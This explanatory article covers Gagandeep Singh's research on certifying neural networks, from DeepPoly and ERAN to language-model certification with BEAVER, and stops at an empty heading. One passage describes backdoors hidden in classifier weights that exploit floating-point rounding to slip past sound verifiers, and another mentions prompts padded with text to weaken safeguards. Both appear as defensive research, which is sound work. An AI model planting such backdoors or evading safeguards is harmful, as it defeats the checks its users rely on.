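# Gagandeep Singh on formal verification and certified robustness of neural networks

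## What it means to certify a neural network

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that aims to prove mathematically how a neural network behaves on whole sets of inputs. A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and produces other numbers, such as a score for each possible label. It does this through layers of simple arithmetic, using weights fixed during training. Developers usually judge a network by running it on examples and counting the mistakes. Verification researchers want a proof that also covers inputs nobody has tried. Gagandeep Singh, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, has worked on such proofs since his doctorate and is best known for a method called DeepPoly.

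Singh earned his first degree at IIT Patna in 2012, then a master's in 2014 and a doctorate in 2020 at ETH Zurich, where Markus Püschel and Martin Vechev supervised him. According to Seidlitz (2021), in *Breakthroughs in Automated Formal Reasoning Lead to Gagandeep Singh's Prestigious Dissertation Award*, Vechev advised him on programming languages and formal methods and Püschel on the design of fast algorithms. His thesis, which covered ordinary numerical software as well as neural networks, won the 2021 dissertation award of ACM SIGPLAN, the main professional body for programming-language research. Ralf Jung also won that year for work on the Rust language, according to SIGPLAN's *John C. Reynolds Doctoral Dissertation Award* page. Singh joined the Illinois faculty in 2021 and leads the FOCAL (Formally Certified Automation and Learning) Lab there. On his own page, he says the lab aims for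 theoretically principled methods "as opposed to 'IT WORKS'". In July 2026, the *Gagandeep Singh* profile from the Siebel School, the university's computing school, still listed him as an assistant professor.

### From adversarial examples to a specification

Much of the interest in these proofs comes from adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. The change can look trivial to a person. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), which introduced DeepPoly, mentions pairs of images that differ only in brightness, or in one pixel, but receive different labels. Attackers typically find such inputs with gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's scores. One successful attack shows that the network is not robust around that image, but a failed attack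 leaves the question open because a better search might still find an adversarial example.

To prove that no attack exists, one must first define which alterations are allowed. A standard choice is the L-infinity ball, which for an image x and a number ε (epsilon) contains every image x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i. All the pixels can change at once, each becoming lighter or darker by up to ε independently of the others. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, then ε = 0.1 lets each one shift by up to a tenth of the full range. Geometrically, the ball is a box with one dimension per pixel. The DeepPoly paper illustrates it with a handwritten 7 and two altered versions, one with every pixel at its lowest permitted value and one with every pixel at its highest. The ball contains these two images and every image whose pixel values lie between theirs.

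The ball is half of what a verifier needs. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, a monograph on the field, write a specification as a pair of formulas: a precondition φ, which fixes the inputs under consideration, and a postcondition ψ, which fixes the outputs that are acceptable for them. If f is the network, the verifier has to establish

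f(φ) ⊆ ψ,

meaning that every output the network can produce from an input in φ lies inside ψ. For robustness, φ is the ball around one image and ψ requires the score of the original label to exceed every other score. A network that recognises the ten digits has nine rival labels to rule out. The verifier therefore looks at nine differences, original score minus rival score, and if it can show that each of them stays above zero across the whole ball, the network is robust there.

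A robustness certificate covers only one image and the inputs close to it, so each new image needs its own proof. Robustness is also separate from accuracy. As the monograph points out, a network that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust and almost useless. A global specification, which isn't tied to a particular image, would give a stronger guarantee. Researchers have verified some for aircraft collision avoidance, where each input is a physical quantity. Nobody has a good way to write one for photographs, because a single pixel has no meaning that a formula could refer to.

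Testing cannot establish even this narrow promise. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. If each pixel could take only its lowest or highest value, the ball would still hold 2⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10²³⁶, and no computer could ever run a network that many times. Even a billion samples would cover a negligible share of the ball. Sampling would be enough if failures were common and evenly spread, but an attacker looks for rare ones.

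### Soundness and completeness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. A verifier can be one without being the other. For example, a program might search for adversarial examples and report "robust" whenever it finds none. Szász and his co-authors note that such a program is complete, because it will never find an adversarial example where none exists. But it is not sound, because it can miss adversarial examples that do exist.

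Most of the verifiers in Singh's work are sound and incomplete, so a "yes" is a proof of robustness, while the alternative is usually "unknown". After an "unknown", the network may have an adversarial example inside the ball, or it may be robust but the verifier's approximation was too coarse to show it. The user can't tell which from the answer alone and gets no counterexample to inspect, so an "unknown" is not evidence of an attack.

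In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), Singh, Gehr and colleagues tested an early verifier called DeepZ on the first 100 MNIST test images. On a network with 34,688 hidden units (the neurons between input and output), DeepZ proved robustness for 97% of the images at ε = 0.1, 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3. These percentages are lower bounds on the share of images for which the network is robust. Of the images DeepZ could no longer verify as ε grew, some are presumably vulnerable to a real attack and others are robust but unproved, and we can't tell from the percentages how many are in each group. The researchers had also trained this network with a technique meant to make such proofs succeed, so one should not expect the same results from an ordinarily trained network.

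Incomplete verifiers are useful because complete ones, which work well on small networks, slow down badly as networks grow. Most of these networks use the ReLU activation function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Each ReLU has two modes, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations of modes, each giving a different linear function. Deciding robustness exactly for such networks is NP-complete, which means that every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. An incomplete verifier fails to prove some true properties, but it answers in seconds or minutes.

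Szász and his co-authors showed that a sound verifier's guarantee applies only to the network as a mathematical function on exact real numbers, and that the same network can behave differently when it runs in rounded arithmetic on hardware.

### Abstract interpretation, worked through on a small network

Singh's verifiers are based on abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing ordinary computer programs. The analyst runs a program on a description of a whole set of inputs instead of on a single input. Each instruction then needs a counterpart, called an abstract transformer, that takes a description of the possible inputs and returns a description of the possible outputs. The transformer is sound if the description it returns covers every output that can occur, though it usually also covers some that cannot.

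Neural networks suit this treatment because a network is a program without loops, a fixed list of additions, multiplications and activation functions. If every transformer is sound, so is the whole chain. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), by Avaljot Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues in the Illinois group, states the argument in two steps. Let X be the input region, N the network, and γ(a) the set of all outputs that the final description a allows. Soundness guarantees that N(X) ⊆ γ(a). If the verifier can then check that γ(a) ⊆ ψ, the true outputs must also lie inside ψ, so the property holds for every input in X.

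The simplest description of a set of numbers is an interval, a lowest and a highest value. Interval analysis attaches one to each neuron and needs only three rules:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- ReLU of [a, b] = [max(0, a), max(0, b)]

The DeepPoly paper illustrates this with a toy network that can be worked through by hand. Its two inputs, x1 and x2, can be thought of as the pixels of a two-pixel image, and each can take any value in [−1, 1]. Two hidden layers follow, then two outputs, x11 and x12, one for each class. The specification is that x11 exceeds x12 for every permitted input, so that the network always picks the first class. The table compares each neuron's interval with the range of values the neuron can actually take.

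| Neuron | Rule | Interval analysis | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | x1 + x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x4 | x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x5 | ReLU(x3) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x6 | ReLU(x4) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x7 | x5 + x6 | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x8 | x5 − x6 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | ReLU(x7) | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x10 | ReLU(x8) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 | x9 + x10 + 1 | [1, 7] | [1, 5] |
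| x12 | x10 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 − x12 | | [−1, 7] | [1, 3] |

In the last row, the true difference never falls below 1, so the specification holds. Interval analysis can only show that the difference lies between −1 and 7. Because that range includes negative numbers, the proof fails and the verifier should return "unknown".

The first error appears at x7. Its interval reaches 4 because x5 and x6 can each reach 2. But x5 equals 2 only when both inputs are 1, which makes x4 = 1 − 1 = 0 and so x6 = 0. For x6 to equal 2, the second input has to be −1, which makes x5 = 0. The two neurons depend on the same inputs and cannot reach 2 at the same time, and their sum never exceeds 2. The intervals don't capture this dependence, so the analysis treats x5 and x6 as unrelated quantities that each range over [0, 2].

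The proof fails, though, because of a second loss of the same kind. Both outputs contain x10, which cancels when x12 is subtracted from x11, leaving x9 + 1. This is at least 1 because x9 is the output of a ReLU. Interval analysis misses the cancellation. It gets a lower bound of −1 by setting x10 to 0 in x11 and to 2 in x12, even though x10 has only one value for any given input. Tighter intervals would not help, because even the true ranges of the two outputs, [1, 5] and [0, 2], overlap. Proving that x11 is always larger requires some record of how the neurons relate to one another.

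Interval analysis succeeds when the region is small enough. If both inputs stay within [−0.4, 0.4], the same rules give x11 a lower bound of 1 and x12 an upper bound of 0.8, which proves the specification. According to Singh and colleagues in the monograph, many verifiers start with this analysis because it takes so little computation, and keep their more computationally demanding methods for the cases it leaves undecided.

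DeepZ tracks some of the dependencies between neurons that intervals ignore. It writes each neuron as a central value plus multiples of shared "noise symbols", unknowns that range over [−1, 1]. For example, x3 becomes e1 + e2 and x4 becomes e1 − e2, so terms they share can cancel in a later layer. This form represents additions and multiplications by weights exactly, but it cannot exactly represent a ReLU whose input may be negative or positive. In that case, Singh and colleagues enclose the function in the parallelogram of smallest area, which adds a new noise symbol. On the toy network, DeepZ proves the specification with a lower bound of 0.25 on the difference, whose true minimum is 1. However, it also allows x7 to lie anywhere from −1 to 3, even though x7 is a sum of two ReLU outputs and can never be negative.

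## DeepPoly and the ERAN verifier

Since 1978, program analysts have had a method, general polyhedra, that fully records the dependencies interval analysis misses. But its constraints can multiply exponentially, so it can't be used on networks with thousands of neurons. In DeepPoly, Singh and colleagues compromise by storing exactly one linear lower bound, one linear upper bound and an interval for each variable in the network. A network with n variables therefore has 2n linear bounds, however many layers it has.

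### One line below and one above

Each linear bound may mention only variables that come earlier in the network. For a weighted sum, both bounds are simply the sum itself. For example, x7 = x5 + x6 becomes x7 ≥ x5 + x6 and x7 ≤ x5 + x6, which loses nothing. The losses come from the activation functions. Suppose a ReLU receives an input x that lies between l and u, and returns y. DeepPoly distinguishes three cases:

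- If u ≤ 0, the input is never positive, so y = 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the input is never negative, so y = x.
- If l < 0 < u, the ReLU can be in either mode, and no single linear formula describes it.

Only the last case needs a relaxation. Its upper bound is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph:

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The lower bound can be y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x. Both are true, and together with the upper line they would enclose the ReLU in a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains it. DeepPoly keeps only the one that leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper lines. The area is u(u − l)/2 with y ≥ 0 and −l(u − l)/2 with y ≥ x. If x ranges over [−1, 3], for example, the areas are 6 and 2, so DeepPoly uses y ≥ x.

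Keeping both lower bounds would make the number of bounds grow exponentially. If x5 and x6 had two lower bounds each, substituting these into x7 = x5 + x6 would produce four lower bounds on x7, one for each combination. A sum of p such variables would have 2ᵖ lower bounds, whereas keeping one per variable gives the sum only one.

### Back-substitution on the toy network

To choose between the three cases, DeepPoly computes an interval for the input of every ReLU by back-substitution. It replaces each variable in a bound with that variable's own bound until only the network's inputs remain. For an upper bound, it uses the variable's upper bound if the coefficient is positive and its lower bound if the coefficient is negative. For a lower bound, it does the reverse.

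In the toy network, x3 and x4 both range over [−2, 2]. The two areas are equal, and DeepPoly then uses zero as the lower bound:

0 ≤ x5 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1 and 0 ≤ x6 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 1.

Since x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 − x2, the upper bound on x7 becomes

x7 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms cancel, and the bounds on x7 tighten from [0, 4] under interval analysis to [0, 3], which is still wider than the true range of [0, 2]. Since x7 cannot be negative, DeepPoly handles the next ReLU exactly, as x9 = x7.

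For the outputs, back-substitution gives x11 the interval [1, 5.5] and x12 the interval [0, 2]. These overlap, so comparing them proves nothing. DeepPoly instead adds one more variable, x13 = x11 − x12, and bounds it directly:

x13 = (x9 + x10 + 1) − x10 = x9 + 1 = x7 + 1.

Now x10 cancels too. Because x7 lies in [0, 3], the difference lies in [1, 4], so the network is robust on the whole input region. The lower bound of 1 is the true minimum, whereas DeepZ's lower bound was only 0.25.

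Back-substitution accounts for most of the running time. In a network with L layers of at most N neurons, bounding one neuron takes on the order of N²L operations, so bounding all of them takes on the order of N³L². Doubling the width can multiply the work by eight, and doubling the depth can multiply it by four. The bounds for neurons in the same layer don't depend on one another, so a computer can calculate them in parallel. A user can also stop the substitution a few layers back and use the intervals already computed for that layer, which is faster but gives looser bounds.

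### The 2019 experiments

Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly on the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. They left out any image that the network already misclassified. The largest network had 88,500 hidden units, which is no longer remarkable. DeepPoly improved on DeepZ in some cases but not in others.

The gains were largest on fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. On an MNIST network with 1,810 hidden units, DeepPoly proved robustness for 69% of the images at ε = 0.01, compared with 46% for DeepZ, and ran up to four times faster. On a network that used tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function, it proved robustness for 94% of the images at ε = 0.015, compared with 1% for DeepZ. This is probably partly because DeepPoly's upper and lower lines can have different slopes,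 while those of DeepZ's parallelograms must be parallel.

The comparison was much closer on convolutional networks, where each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer. The table lists results for the larger convolutional networks, starting with the 34,688-unit network from the 2018 DeepZ tests. All of them had the same kind of training to make them easier to verify.

| Dataset and hidden units | ε | DeepZ proved | DeepPoly proved | DeepZ time | DeepPoly time |
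|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST, 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST, 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST, 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR10, 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
| CIFAR10, 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

DeepPoly was three to ten times slower than DeepZ here, and at ε = 0.2 it proved slightly less. DeepZ was faster because its implementation took better advantage of the fact that most of the weights between two convolutional layers are zero. DeepPoly's extra precision helped only at the larger values of ε, where DeepZ's bounds deteriorated faster.

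The same paper contains what Singh and his coauthors believed to be the first robustness proof for rotated images with realistic blending of pixels. The proof covers one image of a handwritten 3 and a network with 610 hidden units. It allows every pixel to change by up to 0.001 before the image is rotated by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. A single box, meaning a range of values for each pixel, would have to include so many images that no allowed rotation produces that the proof would fail. They therefore split the range of angles into 220 half-degree slices and each slice into 300 pieces. They used interval analysis to bound the pixels in each piece, combined these bounds into one box per slice, and ran DeepPoly on all 220 boxes. The proof took about eight minutes.

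### What ERAN added

ERAN, the ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks, is an open-source toolbox that includes DeepZ, DeepPoly and several extensions. One of these, RefinePoly, starts from DeepPoly's bounds and passes the undecided cases to an optimisation solver that models the two modes of a ReLU exactly. This can decide more cases, but the solver may need exponential time. Two other extensions address DeepPoly's main weaknesses, its loose bounds and running time.

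DeepPoly relaxes each ReLU separately, which limits its precision even before it drops a lower bound. In the toy network, even a verifier that used the full triangle for both x5 and x6 could prove nothing better than x7 ≤ 3. If it analyzed the two neurons together, it could use the fact that |x3| + |x4| never exceeds 2 to obtain x5 + x6 ≤ 2, which is the true maximum. Singh and his co-authors introduced joint relaxations of this kind in their 2019 paper *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*. For every group of k ReLUs, their method computed the exact convex hull (the smallest convex shape containing all possible inputs and outputs) in 2k dimensions. This took so much computation that they could handle only small groups, and few of them.

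*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) replaced the exact hull with an approximation that can be computed in polynomial time. It divides a layer into overlapping groups of k neurons, typically three to five, and encloses the possible inputs of each group in a simple shape with 3ᵏ − 1 faces. It then cuts that shape where an input changes sign, so that every ReLU is linear on each piece, and builds one convex shape that covers the results. The constraints from all the groups go into a linear program, which standard software can solve. PRIMA can process up to a hundred times more groups than the earlier method and also works for smooth activation functions. In the paper's tests, it verified up to 14% more images than previous verifiers on ReLU networks, up to 30% more on sigmoid networks and up to 34% more on tanh networks, though on some ReLU networks it only matched its competitors.

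GPUPoly makes DeepPoly faster without changing the relaxation. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, observed that back-substituting a whole layer at once amounts to multiplying matrices, which graphics processors do quickly. In convolutional networks those matrices are mostly zeros, and standard software ran out of memory at about 170,000 neurons. GPUPoly identifies the earlier neurons that can influence each bound and packs only their coefficients into a small dense matrix. It also skips substitutions that could not improve the result. GPUPoly proved robustness for a 34-layer network of about a million neurons in roughly 34.5 milliseconds, whereas earlier verifiers of comparable precision had reached about 100,000 neurons.

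### Where the approach stands in 2026

Researchers now compare verifiers at VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. ERAN did not enter in 2025 or 2026. α,β-CROWN won both years. Huan Zhang leads its team at Illinois, where Singh also works. In 2025, NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026, α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,279 and PyRAT with 1,814 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Vibecheck was a newcomer whose developers built it in two months, mostly by having an AI model write the code.

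α,β-CROWN has a good deal in common with DeepPoly. It also pushes one lower and one upper linear bound per neuron back through the network, a method that Zhang and others published as CROWN in 2018. Its first addition concerns the lower line of an undecided ReLU. Any line y ≥ λx with λ between 0 and 1 is sound. DeepPoly picks 0 or 1 by comparing areas, while α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to get the best bound on the final output.

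The second addition is branch and bound. If the bounds don't settle a question, the verifier picks an undecided ReLU and splits the inputs into those that make it positive and those that make it negative. The ReLU is exactly linear in each half, so the bounds tighten, and the verifier splits again only where it still has no answer. α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out impossible combinations of values, using a method from *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022). These can link several neurons, as PRIMA's constraints do. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools again combine linear bounds, branch and bound, and graphics processors. PyRAT is closer to DeepZ because it uses the same kind of geometric description.

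In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The tasks included aircraft collision warnings, malware detection, power-grid control and object detection. The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, but parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the problems for the 138-million-parameter network allowed only one pixel to change. The image-recognition transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters and classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. In the text benchmark, the verified network was a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that reads numerical summaries of sentences, and the proofs did not cover the language model that produces those summaries.

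Image classifiers remain hard to verify even when they are trained for it. To build one benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It failed to finish on 2,994 of them, including 14% of the questions about one network. On CIFAR10, one network classified 83.5% of ordinary images correctly and was certified robust on 66% at ε = 2/255. At 8/255, a similar network had 57% accuracy and was certified robust on 35%.

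### Floating-point arithmetic

To account for rounding in its own arithmetic, DeepPoly's implementation stores each coefficient as a small interval and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. Rounding inside the verifier therefore cannot make it certify a false bound. Szász and colleagues' 2025 objection concerns the rounding that happens later, when someone runs the network.

When a computer rounds after each addition, the result can depend on the order of the terms. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order in which a real system adds numbers can vary with the hardware, the software library and even how many images it processes together. If a verifier bounds a sum for only one order, its bounds may not contain the result from another.

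Szász and his co-authors turned this into an attack by hiding a detector neuron in a digit classifier. One version adds 512 ones, then adds and subtracts 2⁵³. Adding from left to right gives 512, but if 2⁵³ comes first, the ones are lost and the result is 0, which switches the network to wrong labels. With a detector that was easier to trigger, they cut the network's accuracy on a graphics processor from 98.11% to 0.11% by feeding it one image at a time instead of ten. DeepPoly caught that backdoor. Like every other verifier in the study, including an earlier version of α,β-CROWN, it missed the 512-ones version and another that activates when a network verified in 64-bit arithmetic runs in 32-bit arithmetic. None of the eight environments they tested triggered the 512-ones backdoor, although a different order of addition would.

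These attacks require tampering with the weights, and the danger to an honestly trained network seems to be much smaller. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates from another verifier that assumes exact arithmetic. On three ordinary image classifiers, he found them only at perturbations of about two millionths or less, and none among the test images at the standard perturbation sizes. After he added huge offsetting constants to the networks, up to 7.9% of the certificates were demonstrably false, while accuracy barely changed. A certificate for a network from an untrusted supplier is therefore less reliable than one for a network that its user trained.

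Szász and his co-authors describe what a fix would need but do not offer one. If a system always performs its operations in the same order, a verifier can follow that order and use the same precision and rounding rules. GPUPoly's developers say that their bounds cover every order and rounding mode. Szász and his colleagues did not test GPUPoly, but they write that they know of no method that is sound when the order varies.

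Murray instead built a certifier that calculates how much the gap between the top score and its rivals could shrink within the allowed region, then adds a bound on the rounding error. It issues a certificate only if the original gap exceeds the total. On MNIST this lowered the share of images that were both correct and certified only from 95.4% to 95.2%, but on CIFAR10 the share fell from 36% to 17%. Measuring the network's rounding errors in advance raised the CIFAR10 share to 27.5%. Murray also ran GPUPoly on five networks. In its 32-bit mode it certified 90% of the images on MNIST and almost none on the other four, because its allowances for rounding accumulate from layer to layer. The comparison somewhat favours Murray's certifier, since he used networks trained for his type of check, and his certifier handles only fully connected networks. Neither tool lost any certificates to rounding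 in 64-bit arithmetic, and neither could certify any images in 16-bit arithmetic.

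## Later work: changed networks and language models

A certificate applies to one exact set of weights, and developers often change the weights after training. They may quantise a network (store its weights at lower precision so that it runs faster) or repair it by training it further on inputs it got wrong. Either change invalidates the proof, even if the new network behaves almost identically to the old one. At Illinois, Singh's group has worked on re-verifying a changed network with less computation than the first proof required. It has also studied language models, for which the specifications in the previous sections are unsuitable.

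### Re-verifying a changed network

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presented IVAN, a tool that verifies a changed network by reusing the tree from an earlier branch-and-bound proof. The tree's root is the original verification problem, each fork is a split on one ReLU, and each leaf is a case the verifier proved. Because the forks refer to ReLUs rather than weights, the same tree applies to any network with the same architecture. The leaves together cover every permitted input, so proving all of them for the new network proves the whole specification. If the verifier cannot prove a leaf, it splits that leaf further. The old tree therefore affects only the speed of the new proof, which remains sound and complete.

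The paper illustrates this with a network that has four ReLUs. Starting from scratch, the verifier computes bounds nine times, once for each of four forks and five leaves. If it starts from the old leaves, it needs only five computations. IVAN saves more by removing splits that didn't help much the first time. It scores each split by how far it raised the lower bound (LB) in the old proof, counting only the worse of the two branches:

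score = min(LB(left), LB(right)) − LB(parent).

In the example, the first split scores badly. IVAN deletes it and keeps one of the two subtrees below it. The resulting tree has three leaves, all of which the verifier can prove for the new network, so it needs three computations instead of nine. If the verifier needs new splits, IVAN uses the same scores to help choose them.

Ugare and colleagues quantised several networks to 16-bit or 8-bit integers and verified them again. IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as a fresh proof for MNIST and CIFAR10 classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for aircraft collision-avoidance networks. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 because pruning had cut a tree from 345 nodes to 28. On the image classifiers, the overall speed-up ranged from 1.9 to 4.4 times with the milder 16-bit quantisation, but only from 1.3 to 2.0 times with 8-bit. Easy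 problems took slightly longer than before, but they were so quick that this hardly mattered.

IVAN loses its advantage when the weights change too much. After random perturbations of 2% to every weight, it was still 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast as starting over. At 10%, it was slower on four of the five networks because reusing the old tree produced poor splits. The experiments covered quantisation and random changes but not repair, and the largest network had 9,508 neurons. IVAN sped up a verifier that solves linear programs on CPUs, so it is unclear how much a GPU-based tool such as α,β-CROWN would gain.

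### The limits of proof sharing

A related technique reuses work across different questions about the same image. Suppose a verifier such as DeepZ has proved that everything inside a large box of values at layer k, called a template, leads to the right label. If a later question produces a set of values at layer k that fits inside the template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. Singh and others had reported useful speed-ups from templates, including for quantised versions of a network.

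Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) tested proof sharing on a much larger scale (*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*), with 750,000 verification queries per network about attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. In these tests, the existing method, which always places templates at layers 2 and 3, made verification up to 1.9 times as fast on some networks but up to 14% slower on others.

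A simple calculation explains how templates can cost time. In a network with L layers, a match at layer k saves (L − k)/L of the work on that question. If a share ρ of the questions match, the total saving is

ρ(L − k)/L,

and it has to exceed the cost of building the templates and checking every question against them. With seven layers, a template at layer 3 and half the questions matching, the saving is 2/7, or about 29%, before those costs. If nothing matches, only the costs remain.

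Whether questions match depends largely on which ReLUs are undecided. If a ReLU is undecided in any question a template covers, the template must leave it undecided too. When each question leaves a different group of ReLUs undecided, a template that covers them all is too loose for the verifier to prove. Das and colleagues found that networks trained for certification generally had more matches than others. Their tool, FastCert, tries 200 sample questions per image, then decides whether to use templates and where to put them. It was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed recipe on average. Where templates were useless, the time lost was 1.6% with FastCert and 10.1% with the fixed recipe. They did not test IVAN's trees, which store a different part of the proof.

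The group has also worked on checking the verifiers themselves, which researchers usually prove sound by hand. In *ConstraintFlow* (2024), Singh, Sarita and colleagues introduced a language in which a verifier such as DeepPoly takes tens of lines instead of thousands. In *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025), they added a procedure that either proves a verifier written this way sound for networks of any depth, up to a chosen layer width, or finds the error. The procedure caught bugs they had planted, but it checks the mathematics on exact real numbers, not the code that people run. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) narrowed this gap with a compiler that turns such a description into a working verifier.

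### From perturbed images to distributions of prompts

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes its response one token at a time, usually choosing each at random according to probabilities it computes. Neither half of a robustness specification applies to a language model.

The first difficulty is defining the ball of allowed inputs. A pixel can become slightly lighter without changing what a picture shows, but a token cannot be changed slightly. Replacing one token can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "safe" becomes "unsafe", while two prompts with the same meaning may share hardly any tokens. One could instead add noise to the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but most of the resulting points would not correspond to any text a person could type. The condition on the output is just as hard to define.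 For an image classifier, it compares a few scores, but whether a language model's response is harmful depends on the whole text, and the model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

The group's first answer was to certify a failure rate instead of the absence of failures. A user defines a distribution of prompts, draws prompts from it independently, runs the model on each and has an automatic detector check the responses. In *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Chaudhary and colleagues used this method to measure bias. Each sample is a set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, such as requests to complete a sentence about a male or a female gunsmith. Some distributions also add randomly generated text meant to weaken the model's safeguards. The detector checks whether the responses show a stereotype or treat the groups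 differently.

The number of failures then gives a Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains every failure rate that the count does not rule out. At 95% confidence, a rate is ruled out if it would produce a count at least that low, or at least that high, no more than 2.5% of the time. When n samples contain no failures, the highest remaining rate p satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025.

For n = 50 this gives p ≈ 7.1%, so fifty clean results are compatible with a model that fails about one time in fourteen. Bringing the limit below 1% would take 368 clean samples, and bringing it below 0.01% would take about 37,000.

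Such a certificate requires no access to the model's weights, and the mathematics is the same for a model of any size. But it covers only the chosen distribution. An attacker can use a prompt from outside that distribution, or one so rare within it that sampling would almost never find it. The certificate's usefulness therefore depends largely on how well the distribution represents the danger. Chaudhary and colleagues later developed Lumos, a programming language for writing these distributions. The user describes the possible prompts as a graph, and the program builds random prompts from parts of that graph and passes them to a statistical certifier. Certifying a new property then requires a new description instead of a purpose-built sampling program.

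### BEAVER

Checking one response per prompt can easily miss a model that answers a prompt harmfully one time in ten. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower problem of a single prompt. Their verifier, also called BEAVER, computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model gives an acceptable response, counting all the responses it could give. It does not sample, so the bounds have no confidence level.

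What counts as acceptable is up to an oracle, a fixed, deterministic check that reads a complete response and accepts or rejects it. BEAVER also needs the model's token probabilities. One run of the model, called a forward pass, gives the probability of every possible next token after a partial response. The probability of a whole response s = t₁t₂…tₙ to a prompt p is the product of these:

μ(s) = P(t₁ | p) × P(t₂ | p, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | p, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

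BEAVER arranges the responses in a tree. The root is an empty response, each branch adds a token, and a special end token completes a response. At every step, BEAVER picks the unresolved branch with the highest probability. If its response is complete, the oracle accepts or rejects it. Otherwise, BEAVER runs one forward pass to find all its continuations, which become new unresolved branches. The probability of an acceptable response is at least the total probability of the responses accepted so far, and at most 1 minus the total probability of those rejected.

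Suppose a user asks for a command that lists files, and the oracle rejects any response containing "rm", the command that deletes them. The first forward pass gives "ls" a probability of 0.60, "rm" 0.30 and all other first tokens combined 0.10. BEAVER then runs a second pass on "ls", which gives a probability of 0.9 that the response ends there. The oracle accepts this complete response, which has a probability of 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54. "rm" is now the most likely unresolved branch. A third pass gives a probability of 0.8 that the response ends after "rm", and the oracle rejects that response, which has a probability of 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24.

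The remaining 0.22 is unresolved, so the probability of an acceptable response lies between 0.54 and 0.76. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt "risky" if this probability is below their threshold of 0.9, and "safe" otherwise. Here even the upper bound is below 0.9, so BEAVER can certify the prompt as risky after three passes. If the bounds lay on either side of 0.9, the prompt would stay "open".

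BEAVER can reject a whole branch early when later tokens cannot undo a violation. Every response that starts with "rm" breaks the rule, so BEAVER could have rejected that branch after the first pass, which would have avoided the third pass and lowered the upper bound to 0.70.

Choosing the most likely branch is also provably efficient. Suppose the user wants to resolve everything with a probability above some tolerance ε. A longer response can never be more probable than its beginning, so any verifier that builds the tree this way has to expand every partial response with probability above ε. BEAVER expands only those. Since a modern model has around 150,000 possible tokens, BEAVER drops the least likely continuations to save memory, but it adds their probability to the upper bound so the result remains sound.

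### What the tests found

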